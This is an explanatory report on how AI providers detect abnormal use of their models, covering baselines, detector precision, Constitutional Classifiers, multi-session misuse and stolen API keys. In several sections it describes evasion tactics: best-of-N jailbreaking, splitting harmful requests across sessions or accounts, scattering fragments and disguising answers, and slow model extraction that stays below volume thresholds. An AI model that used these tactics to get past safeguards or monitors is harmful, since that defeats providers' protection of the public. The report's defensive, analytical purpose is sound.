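# Monitoring abnormal interactions between people, software agents and AI models

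## How people and programs reach an AI model, and what the provider can record

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. The most capable models run in data centres, and people and businesses use them over the internet as customers of the company that runs the model, called the provider. Most customers want ordinary things, such as a translation or working code. A few want help with a break-in, want to copy the model, or are using someone else's account. Others send strange traffic only because their software has broken. Providers watch incoming requests for signs of these problems, a practice called monitoring.

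Monitoring covers interactions, each made up of one or more requests to a model and the model's responses. "Abnormal" can mean anything from rare to harmful. Following a request from the sender to the model and back shows what information a provider has to work with.

### From a chat window, and from a program

A person logs in to a chat application and sends a question. The application links the question to their account, adds the conversation so far, and passes the whole text to the model. The model generates its response in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and the application displays them. A follow-up question belongs to the same session, which is a series of requests with a shared history.

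Programs reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which software sends requests and receives responses. OpenAI's *API Overview* requires every request to carry a secret credential, usually a key, that ties it to an organisation and a project. The response includes a unique request ID, the processing time, and the number of requests and tokens the customer has left before it reaches its limit. The key shows only that the sender has it, so the provider cannot use it to distinguish the customer from a thief with a copy.

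The main API of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory between requests, so the program sends the full conversation every time. That helps anyone monitoring the traffic, because a late request contains the earlier exchanges, although the program assembles that history and could alter it. In Anthropic's sample exchange, the greeting "Hello, Claude" uses 12 input tokens and the reply uses 6 output tokens. Each successful response also has a field, explained in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, that gives the reason the model stopped, for example because it had finished or had declined to respond.

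### One instruction, many calls

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, so that the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Suppose a developer sends a coding agent one message, telling it to repair a failing test. The first request to the model contains her message and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to do something, in this case to open a file. The agent's software opens the file, adds its contents to the history and sends everything back to the model. The next response may be a call to run the test, and the one after that a call to edit the code. The loop continues, without another message from the developer, until the model produces a response with no tool call, which is the final answer.

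*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports how long these loops run in about 4,300 sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, collected from 43 developers. One instruction led on average to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, but the median instruction needed only one model call after the first, and two tool calls. The top tenth of instructions needed at least 20 model calls after the first, and the top hundredth at least 86. Instructions that lead to dozens of calls are therefore a normal part of this traffic, though not typical of it. Because the developers were recording their own daily work, the numbers are a poor guide to what other people's agents do.

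A much larger sample shows the same pattern. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied 11.7 million model requests made over two weeks on a commercial platform for general-purpose agents. The median task took two requests. Among tasks that a user started, the longest 1% took 39 or more. Whole sessions get longer still because a session can contain many instructions. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agent sessions on the code-hosting site GitHub, cloud coding agents made an average of 45.6 tool calls per session.

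Even in a chat product, most of a user's traffic may be requests that no person directly prompted. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) counts model calls in several Microsoft 365 products. In Deep Research, an agent that answers questions by searching at length, the application issued 89.3% of the calls with no new input from a person. In Enterprise Chat, the least agent-like of the products, the share was 59.9%.

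### Three kinds of caller

A person who types each message is the simplest caller, and the result is a human-to-model interaction.

A fixed script is a program that somebody wrote in advance. A shop might run one every night that puts each of the day's customer reviews into the same template ("Is this review positive or negative?") and sends it to the model. The script may send ten thousand requests without a person looking at any of them, but a person decided beforehand what to ask.

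Nobody decides an agent's requests in advance. The model's output determines the next request, so the same starting instruction can lead to quite different requests on different days.

Scripts and agents are both automated callers, meaning software that sends requests without a person writing each one. Writers often use "model-to-model" loosely for either. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a software security foundation, lists "model-to-model or system-to-system interactions" as one item to monitor. From here on, this report uses a narrower, more useful sense, in which an interaction is model-to-model when another model, or a program driven by one, writes the requests. This excludes the shop's nightly script but includes the later calls in the coding agent's loop, even though the developer's own instruction opened that session as a human-to-model interaction.

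These categories are hard to separate in real traffic. The Microsoft figures combine calls that resulted from a model's choice with any that came from a fixed routine. Automated activation, rather than a user, started 35.8% of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues examined. Those tasks arrived fairly evenly through the day, while the tasks that people started followed working hours.

### What the provider can record

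The most detailed record is the content, meaning what the caller sent and what the model wrote back. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of a violation. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. Content also includes tool calls, which are part of the model's response, and tool results, which come back in the next request. The provider can therefore read both even if the tool ran on the customer's machine, but it can't see what else the tool did there. The provider also has the model's protected reasoning, which is text that the model writes before it answers and that the provider hides from the user.

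Providers can also record metadata, the facts about a request other than its content, such as the account, time, size, network address and client software. Each response comes with token counts and a stop reason, so a provider could count how often a model refused an account's requests without reading them. OpenAI also holds account profiles, usage statistics and billing information. Its list of account events includes successful and failed logins, new keys, and changes to rate limits or to the list of permitted network addresses. Such records can matter when the prompts look innocent. For example, a provider would have reason to investigate forty new accounts that shared one payment card, whatever they asked about.

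For agents, OWASP recommends logging much more: each tool's name and arguments, the identity behind the call, whether a human approved it, and identifiers that link the steps so an investigator can reconstruct the session. This advice is for everyone who runs such a system, and a model's provider can follow only part of it alone. For example, the provider learns that a person clicked "approve" in the customer's software only if that software reports it.

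The main gap in the record arises because many requests reach the provider through an intermediary, such as a reseller, cloud host, gateway or application. If a homework app sends the questions of 100,000 pupils through one key, the provider sees a single, very busy customer. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that applications attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user that does not reveal who the user is. Gateways can forward such codes, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes. Customers have a reason to supply them, because without identifiers OpenAI may respond to suspicious activity involving its cybersecurity models by suspending the whole organisation, when it might otherwise suspend one user.

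No single party sees everything, and how much a provider can record also depends partly on what its customers have agreed to. OpenAI offers approved business customers zero data retention, which keeps their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, with narrow exceptions. Cloud hosts have their own retention settings. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, blocks requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 unless the customer has turned on data sharing with the model's provider.

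### Monitoring, filtering and rate limiting

A filter reads a single request or response and either allows or blocks it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a very simple kind that uses a second language model to judge whether the text is harmful. Because a filter judges each message separately, a person can evade it by splitting a harmful job into steps that each look harmless, or by spreading the steps over several accounts.

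Rate limiting caps how many messages an account can send in a given period, whatever they contain. This helps security by slowing attacks. In an example from OWASP, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week at one interaction per minute, which gives the defender time to notice. But a rate limit doesn't stop an attack that works on the first try, and an attacker can send more messages by using many accounts.

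Monitoring looks for patterns across requests, sessions or accounts, and triggers a response when it finds one. Axios, in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), reported an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or which security tools can detect an intruder. Many security staff ask the same questions, so a filter could reasonably pass each message, but the sequence might reveal an attack. Anthropic gives a different example, "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

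A system that deletes each interaction as soon as it has checked it can't detect patterns that span many interactions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for storing data for a period because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across many sessions and accounts. It adds that thefts of business customers' credentials are hard to detect without seeing the traffic. This is a good argument as far as detection is concerned, but it doesn't establish who should hold the data or for how long.

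In practice the three controls pass information to one another. OWASP recommends logging every breach of a rate limit. For GPT-5, a model released in 2025, OpenAI first sorts each request by level of risk, as a filter would, then monitors organisations for repeated high-risk requests. If it finds them, it returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model.

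### How to score a detector

Any detector misses some abnormal cases and flags some normal ones. Three figures describe how often it makes these mistakes. To see how the figures differ, suppose a provider runs a detector over 10,000 accounts, of which 50 are abnormal.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal accounts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal accounts | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
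| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of abnormal cases that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags, here 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are abnormal, here 40 out of 239, or about 17%.

The detector is wrong about five of every six accounts it flags, despite a false positive rate of only 2%, because abnormal accounts are rare here. Two percent of the normal accounts is a much larger group than 80% of the abnormal ones. If 500 of the 10,000 accounts were abnormal, the same detector would flag 400 of them along with 190 normal accounts, and its precision would rise to 68%. To work out a detector's precision, readers therefore need to know how common abnormal accounts are, as well as its detection rate and false positive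 rate.

The rates also depend on what counts as one case, which could be a request, a session, an account, or a traffic window (a batch of requests that the detector judges as a whole). This choice matters more with agents. If a detector flags one normal request in a thousand, a person who sends a single message has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm. An agent that turns one instruction into 20 requests has about a 2% chance of triggering at least one, if the detector's errors are independent. They probably aren't, because each of the agent's requests repeats most of the previous one, so the true figure could be much lower.

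## What makes an interaction abnormal

Security guides often tell companies to watch for odd traffic without explaining what counts as odd. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, for example, recommends regularly auditing interactions with a model for "suspicious activities" but doesn't define the phrase. A general definition would be hard to write because, as *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out, the meaning of "anomaly" differs fundamentally between fields. In AI services, people use "abnormal" in at least four senses, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

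### Rare, forbidden, off-purpose, harmful

An interaction is statistically rare if it lies far from the baseline, the record of past traffic with which a provider compares new traffic. Applying this definition requires choosing a quantity to measure, a baseline and a cut-off. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) mentions two standard deviations as a possible cut-off, a standard deviation being roughly the typical distance of a measurement from the average. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes a system in which language models grade login behaviour from 0 to 5 and any grade of 2 or more counts as an anomaly, though a cut-off of 3 would also be reasonable.

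An interaction is contrary to the service's rules if it breaks the terms or usage policies that the customer accepted. It is outside the caller's declared purpose if the caller, or the business that set up the caller's access, stated a purpose for that access and the interaction serves a different one. OWASP recommends limiting permissions by purpose in this way, so that each group can use a model only for the tasks it must perform. An interaction is harmful if it damages someone or materially helps someone do damage, not counting the provider's computing costs.

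None of these senses implies any other. We can show this by finding, for each sense, an interaction that is abnormal only in that sense.

An interaction can be rare without being abnormal in other ways. For example, a linguist asks a model about the grammar of Manx, a language with very few speakers. Perhaps nobody else asks anything similar that week, but her request breaks no rule, belongs to the research she signed up to do and hurts nobody.

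Traffic can break a provider's rules and still be ordinary in every other way. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools such as OpenCode, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. The tools sent headers that made Anthropic's servers treat their requests as coming from its own program, Claude Code, so that developers could run heavy automated work on a flat-rate subscription. This broke the rules, but the tools were popular, and developers mostly used them to write software, as they would have used Claude Code. During the crackdown, Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically banned some accounts, which the company called an error and began to reverse. By May, a rule change had made much the same traffic acceptable. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that Anthropic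 was bringing back support for outside agent tools on paid plans, with a separate monthly credit to pay for them.

An interaction can be abnormal only because it is off-purpose. Suppose an airline sets up an assistant to answer questions about flights, and passengers keep asking it for dinner recipes. These requests are common, the provider's rules allow them, and they harm nobody. The airline may still want to know about them, since it pays for the answers.

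Interactions that are harmful but otherwise normal are harder to find, because providers' rules forbid most deliberate harm. The clearest examples are malfunctions. For example, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, one summary leaves out an allergy, and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug. The request is like thousands before it, the hospital has permission to send it, and summarising notes is the declared purpose.

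### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Most detection software measures rarity, because a program can compute it without knowing anyone's rules or intentions. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) sets out the standard division of rare events into three types.

A point anomaly is a single item that stands out from the rest, such as a card payment far above anything its owner normally spends. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent with a function for sending money that typically handles amounts below $1,000. The model then calls it with a far larger sum.

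A contextual anomaly is abnormal only in particular circumstances. To find one, an analyst separates the contextual attributes, which define the circumstances, from the behavioural attributes, which describe what happened. In a record of monthly temperatures, the month is contextual and the temperature is behavioural, so 35°F is normal in winter but anomalous in summer. In an AI application, the context might be the caller's identity. A call that deletes a customer's record is routine when an administrator requests it, but would be a warning sign if it came through an agent acting for a user with few privileges. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends watching for this mismatch.

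In a collective anomaly, the group is abnormal although each member may look ordinary. Someone who wants to copy a model can send it thousands of queries that would each look reasonable to a reviewer. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore tests whether a batch of queries as a whole differs from trusted traffic.

Chandola and colleagues note that collective anomalies can occur only among related items. A provider can relate interactions only through something recorded, such as a shared account, session or payment card. If an application doesn't supply user identifiers, the provider can't group one user's questions, though it can still spot a single bizarre request. This limit matters because the anomalies worth finding were contextual or collective in most of the fields their survey covered, while most research on algorithms had concentrated on point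 anomalies.

### Rare compared with what?

A provider can use the account's own past, a peer group of similar accounts, or all traffic as the baseline for judging an event. Suppose a small accounting firm usually sends about 200 requests a day, and sends 6,000 on the last day of the tax year. A common measure of how unusual this is, the z-score, is the observed number minus the baseline's average, divided by the baseline's standard deviation. With invented but plausible figures, the z-scores for the three baselines are very different.

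| Baseline | Average requests | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The firm's own ordinary days | 200 | 50 | 116 |
| Other accounting firms, same date | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| All business accounts, same date | 20,000 | 90,000 | −0.2 |

With a cut-off of two standard deviations, the firm's day is far outside the normal range for its own past but within the normal range for its peers. Its activity is slightly below average for all business accounts.

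Each baseline also has a weakness. An account's past is no help if the account is new, or if its owner has abused the service in the same way since the first day. A peer group works only if the provider chooses the peers well. An account in a ring of forty fraudulent accounts will look normal if it is compared with the other thirty-nine. Comparing an account with all traffic misses a lot because the traffic is so varied. In the table, an account would have to send more than 200,000 requests in a day to pass the cut-off. When the comparison is by topic or language, though, it makes members of every small group look odd, including the Manx linguist.

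Combining several baselines helps identify abnormal behaviour. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes a security product, Sentinel, that compares each user with their own history, their peers and the whole organisation. It picks peers mainly by shared security groups and mailing lists, gives small groups more weight, and keeps the 20 closest. One sample search looks for failed sign-ins from a country where the user has never connected before and their peers rarely connect. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on investigating such incidents notes that a false alarm is more likely if the user's peers usually connect from the same place.

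Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI model invocation* describes a simpler commercial alert based on one identity's past activity. The security company's software reads a customer's audit logs from AWS or Google Cloud and raises the alert when a cloud identity, which can belong to a person or a program, calls an AI model for the first time. The training period is 30 days, and the company rates the alert's severity as "Informational". It advises investigators to check which models the identity called and whether it did anything else unusual.

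The low rating seems right, because the description fits an employee trying a model for the first time or a newly installed program, but not a thief who steals the key of a program that calls models all day. The length of the training period also matters. If it is only 30 days, a program that uses a model to write a quarterly report will look new every quarter.

### How baselines go stale

Normal use can change quickly when a new product arrives. Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025, and by VentureBeat's account it stayed a niche tool for much of the year. Its use grew rapidly in December, helped by a plugin called "Ralph Wiggum" that feeds each failure back to the model until the code passes its tests. These long, repetitive loops became a popular way to work within weeks, but a monitoring team that had built its baseline in the autumn would have found them very strange.

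The obvious remedy is to keep updating the baseline. Dorothy Denning, whose 1987 paper founded this branch of security research, proposed giving recent behaviour more weight, according to Gates and Taylor. Microsoft builds its baselines from as little as 10 days of activity for uncommon actions and up to six months for others, and its software rebuilds a baseline each time one is needed.

If a baseline is updated with recent activity, gradually increasing abuse can become part of what it treats as normal. Suppose a detector flags any day on which an account sends more than twice its average over the previous 30 days. An account that grows by 5% a day never triggers it, because each day's total stays below 1.96 times that average. After 90 days, the account is sending about 80 times as many requests as when it started. Averaging over a longer period would catch this growth, but the detector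 would also keep treating last year's habits as normal after a new model had changed them.

The provider can solve part of this problem by recording the causes of change along with the traffic. OWASP recommends logging each deployment of a new model version so that an investigator can see whether a shift in behaviour began on the day of a release. It also advises operators not to carry over an agent's earned trust when its model, tools or operator changes. The agent has to build a new record because the old one in effect describes a different program.

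### Five hard cases

The four senses come apart in cases that providers can expect to meet.

| Case | Rare? | Against the rules? | Off-purpose? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight batch job | At first | Depends on the plan | No | No |
| Authorised security tester | Yes | Depends on the provider's permission | Not within the agreed scope | No, if the tester keeps to it |
| Model evaluation | Yes, as a group | Depends on who runs it | No | Usually not |
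| Surge of new customers | Yes, as a group | No | No | No |
| Patient abuser | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The shop whose script classifies ten thousand reviews every night fits two of OWASP's warning signs. It sends far more requests than a normal user, and its inputs are very uniform, which can mean that someone is copying the model. After a few weeks, the provider can see from the shop's history that this pattern is normal for it. The first night is harder to judge because the provider has only the content of the requests and whatever the customer said when signing up. Whether the job breaks a rule may also depend on how the shop pays. When Anthropic blocked the outside tools, it kept metered API access as an approved route for high-volume automation, so a developer could be allowed to run an overnight loop on one plan but not on another.

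Requests alone are almost no help in judging whether an authorised security tester's use of a model is abnormal. The tester is hired to attack a company's systems and report the weaknesses, and so asks for the same help a criminal would want. The authorisation is in a contract the model's provider hasn't seen, and the company's consent doesn't bind the provider, which may have its own rules about who can ask for such help. The declared purpose is the most useful evidence here, provided that someone checks it. Even then, approval attaches to an account, and OWASP warns that authentication confirms identity and not intent. A criminal who steals the tester's key also gets the tester's exemption. A tester who moves from the agreed systems to somebody else's has also left the declared purpose, but the target's name may be the only thing that changes in the prompts.

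Researchers evaluating a model may send it the same question thousands of times, with small changes in wording, to see how consistent its answers are. An attacker who rewords a forbidden request until the model accepts it produces a similar pattern. Reading the prompts is often enough to distinguish the two, because questions from a school mathematics test, for example, are plainly not an attack. But the prompts don't show whether the evaluator is allowed to use the model this way, since a university could send prompts that a competitor is barred from sending. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Sources told Wired that OpenAI had used Claude to benchmark its own models and test safety responses, and according to VentureBeat, Anthropic treated this as a breach of its restrictions on competitors.

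Network engineers call a harmless rush of visitors to one site a "flash crowd", and a surge of new customers to an AI provider is similar. If a lecturer sets 300 students an assignment to complete with an AI model, the provider may see 300 new accounts within an hour, all on the university's network and all asking nearly the same thing. This is a real collective anomaly, and it closely resembles one person operating 300 accounts. The accounts have no history to compare against, and their closest peers are each other, so the explanation has to come from outside the traffic, for instance from knowing that the network belongs to a university and that term has started. Chandola and colleagues distinguish anomalies from novel patterns, such as a new topic in a discussion group, which analysts typically add to the model of normal behaviour after detecting them. A provider can treat a surge the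 same way once it has found an innocent explanation.

The opposite problem is an abuser who works slowly enough to look normal. Suppose someone needs 10,000 answers to copy part of a model's skill, and similar customers send about 100 requests a day. At that rate the job takes 100 days, and no daily count looks unusual. Chandola and colleagues list this among the field's basic difficulties: malicious people adapt to make their actions appear normal. No baseline for daily volume will expose an account with average volume, so the provider has to measure something else, such as what the 10,000 questions have in common, or judge the content directly against its rules.

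### "Abuse is rare, so rare traffic deserves suspicion"

People often justify anomaly detection with this argument, which sounds almost self-evident. Written out, it needs three premises, all of which Gates and Taylor identified in research on network security:

1. Abuse is a small share of all traffic.
2. Abuse looks different from ordinary use.
3. Traffic that looks different is mostly abuse.

Abuse can be a small or large share of activity, depending on what one counts. Gates and Taylor cite a day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on which 138 outside machines each probed at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. These machines made about 8 million connection attempts in total, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. If probing counts as an attack, attacks were normal traffic that day. Abuse may well be uncommon across all of an AI provider's accounts,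 but it could account for nearly all the activity on a single stolen key.

Abuse looks different from normal use when the abuser is careless, but not when the abuser is patient or has studied a detector's blind spots and fitted the attack inside them. OWASP says that attackers "obviously behave differently than normal users do", but concedes in the same entry that some malicious input is not anomalous, which is more accurate.

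The third premise, that anomalous activity is malicious, is the weakest. It doesn't follow from the other two, just as the fact that most professional basketball players are tall doesn't mean that most tall people are professional basketball players. Gates and Taylor describe a study that sorted network anomalies into eight classes, only four of which were potentially malicious. The rest included equipment failures, flash crowds and very large but legitimate transfers.

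A provider that looks at enough features will also find something rare about many of its customers. If it measures 100 unrelated features of each account and calls the most extreme 1% on each feature rare, about 63% of normal accounts will be rare in at least one respect (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real features overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

Unusual behaviour is still a good reason to review an account before others, but a poor reason to suspend it. Suppose the detector in the earlier example of 10,000 accounts flags them simply for looking unusual. A flag then raises the probability of abuse from 0.5% to about 17%, so about five in six flagged accounts are innocent. Microsoft, which sells this kind of software, also cautions that anomalies on their own do not necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behaviour.

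Several weak signals about the same identity can add up to a strong one. In simulated tests, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that behaviour-based detectors working alone raised far too many alerts. The same signals became precise when the system weighted them by rarity, added them up for each identity and passed them along the links between identities. The paper also argues for keeping such detectors despite their noise, because an attacker with valid credentials and legitimate tools leaves no known-bad pattern to match.

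Gates and Taylor recommend that the defender first decide which malicious activity to look for, then ask which of its features might be unusual. For a stolen key, a provider might look for an unfamiliar network address, different client software and a sudden change of subject, all on the same day. Each of these changes is common among honest customers, for example when they travel or update a program. The combination justifies calling the customer because a new person using the key would produce all three at once.

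## Abnormal use by a single person or account

A provider that has doubts about an account can read a single exchange (one message and the model's response), a whole conversation, or everything the account has sent over weeks. Reading more of the account's activity costs more and requires more stored data. The most detailed published measurements are for single exchanges.

### Judging one exchange

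Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes three automatic methods for detecting harmful text. The first is the simple filter mentioned earlier, which asks an ordinary language model whether a text is harmful. It is easy to set up but slow and expensive on heavy traffic. The second is a model trained specifically for this task, which takes longer to build but usually costs less to run. The third is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the monitored model produces internally. Probes are the cheapest, but the provider generally has to retrain them for each new model.

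In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took the second route to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which might permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model then wrote requests and responses for each category, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards.

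They used this material to train two classifiers. The input classifier scored the user's prompt. The output classifier scored the response after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete response would be harmful. If that score passed a threshold, the system stopped the response.

Anthropic's 2025 post *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, but the system needed 23.7% more computing. The refusal rate on real traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers. This is a difference of about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance.

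A fixed list of prompts doesn't test attackers who change tactics when they fail, so Anthropic also invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. In more than 300,000 chats, 339 people tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Four succeeded on all eight, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any question in the subject. The participants had some help that a criminal would lack, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

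### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a long, innocent-looking text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that only someone who had seen the prompt could understand it. Such tricks also make the model less useful. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The gap between those two scores is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance even less.

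The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the prompt. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. But the safeguard needed 50% more computation, because a larger model had to check every response.

The final system saves money by using a probe to check everything and a larger classifier to check only what looks suspicious:

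1. As Claude processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which gives a score for how harmful the exchange looks at that point.
2. The software keeps a running average of the scores, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm.
3. If the average passes a threshold, a second classifier, trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
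4. The software combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses the request if the total is too high.

A score of zero means harm is as likely as not, and a negative score means harm is less likely than not. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the second classifier gives it −3, for a combined score of −0.25. With a cut-off of zero, the user gets an answer, although the probe's score alone would have led to a refusal. The probe can flag many exchanges without annoying anyone, because a flag only triggers a second check.

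Training the probe was awkward because each example had one label for the whole exchange. Imagine two exchanges that open with the same harmless question, after which only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the opening as fifty-fifty. The researchers instead gave each position t in the exchange the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ),

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens and the sum runs over all positions. A position that scores 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can therefore call a harmless opening harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm costs it a lot.

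| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two trained classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4's traffic. The refusal rate improved less than it first seems. It was 0.05% in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But in the researchers' own comparison, the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

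The security result is encouraging, but it rests on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. If the final system were only as strong as the two trained classifiers in sequence, testers would still have found at most one weakness about half the time, assuming equally skilled and independent attempts. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two trained classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

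### Harmful requests spread over several turns

The warning sign that a person has split a forbidden request into parts is that the parts together amount to something the model would have refused as a single request. Honest users also often work in parts, as when students learn a subject one question at a time or programmers write a program one function at a time.

The provider gives the classifier the whole conversation so that it can score each new response in the context of the earlier turns. A list of quantities that might be harmless on its own could be alarming after three questions about a poison. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier works this way within one conversation.

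The user can escape this check by starting a new conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who built surveillance malware by dividing the job into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread the work over later, smaller sessions. A group in Yemen writing rocket guidance software also divided its work so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

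These cases show that the tactic sometimes works. They can't show how often, because Anthropic can report only the operations it eventually found.

### Adding up an account's history

To connect the sessions, a provider's software can store a score for every exchange, add up the scores for each account, and send the accounts with the highest totals to an investigator with a summary of their activity. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

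Weak signals can add up quickly. Suppose one account in 200 is abusive, and abusive accounts are twice as likely as normal ones to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the probability of abuse from 0.5% to 1%. Five raise it to 14%, and ten to 84%.

This calculation treats each question as independent evidence, which is often wrong. A student on a security course might ask all ten in one evening for a single assignment. The provider should therefore give ten questions on one subject much less weight than ten separate reasons for suspicion.

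Human review helps here because people may be better than software at judging complicated or ambiguous cases. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that it is slow and requires someone to read private conversations.

### Repeated probing of refusals

People trying to break a safeguard usually fail many times first. The 339 participants in Anthropic's public demonstration averaged nearly 900 chats each. Even if the successful attempt gets past the exchange classifier, the provider has a record of the failures. After the demonstration, Anthropic suggested watching for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigating them more closely, and updating the classifiers if those users had found a weakness.

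The simplest detector counts the flags on each account. If 0.05% of harmless messages set off the classifier at random, a person who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one flag, so a single flag is very weak evidence of abnormal use. The chance of five or more flags is below one in 5,000.

Flags aren't spread randomly across users, though. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. A toxicologist could easily get five flags in a week of ordinary work. People whose requests are wrongly refused will also reword them and try again, as attackers do.

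It therefore helps to compare the flagged messages with one another. Five different questions about toxicology suggest that the person works in the field, while fifty versions of one question suggest an attack or an evaluation. The counter does not catch a person who spreads failed attempts over several accounts, or who gets a working jailbreak from somebody else and succeeds at the first attempt.

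### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

According to Anthropic, a thief who takes over an account can resell its key, use computing that the owner pays for, and send traffic under the owner's name. The usual warning sign is a sudden change from the account's past behavior, but a product launch or a faulty program that keeps repeating its requests can also cause one.

Some thefts are easy to distinguish from normal use. In February 2026, someone used a small Mexican startup's stolen API key to run up $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models in about two days, according to the developer's account reported by Techzine. The startup normally spent about $180 a month. If the charges accrued at an even rate, they would have exceeded a normal month's spending in just over six minutes.

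The developer complained that Google had no "basic guardrails for catastrophic usage anomalies", according to Tom's Hardware. If his figures are right, the complaint seems fair, because even a simple rule, such as pausing the account at twenty times its normal monthly spending and checking with the owner, would have prevented more than 95% of the charges.

Google's software did suspend a customer's project in April 2026, if the customer's forum post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, is accurate. The project had been idle for five months when a thief spent about $6,000 in roughly 40 minutes, and the suspension came shortly afterwards. The anomaly was easy to detect, but at $150 a minute even a short delay was expensive.

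Thieves can work much faster than that. Business Standard (2026) describes a case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an intruder took over a cloud identity and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The intruder had first tested the account's permissions and, when blocked, obtained wider ones. Those steps gave the cloud host a chance to notice the intruder before the first request reached a model.

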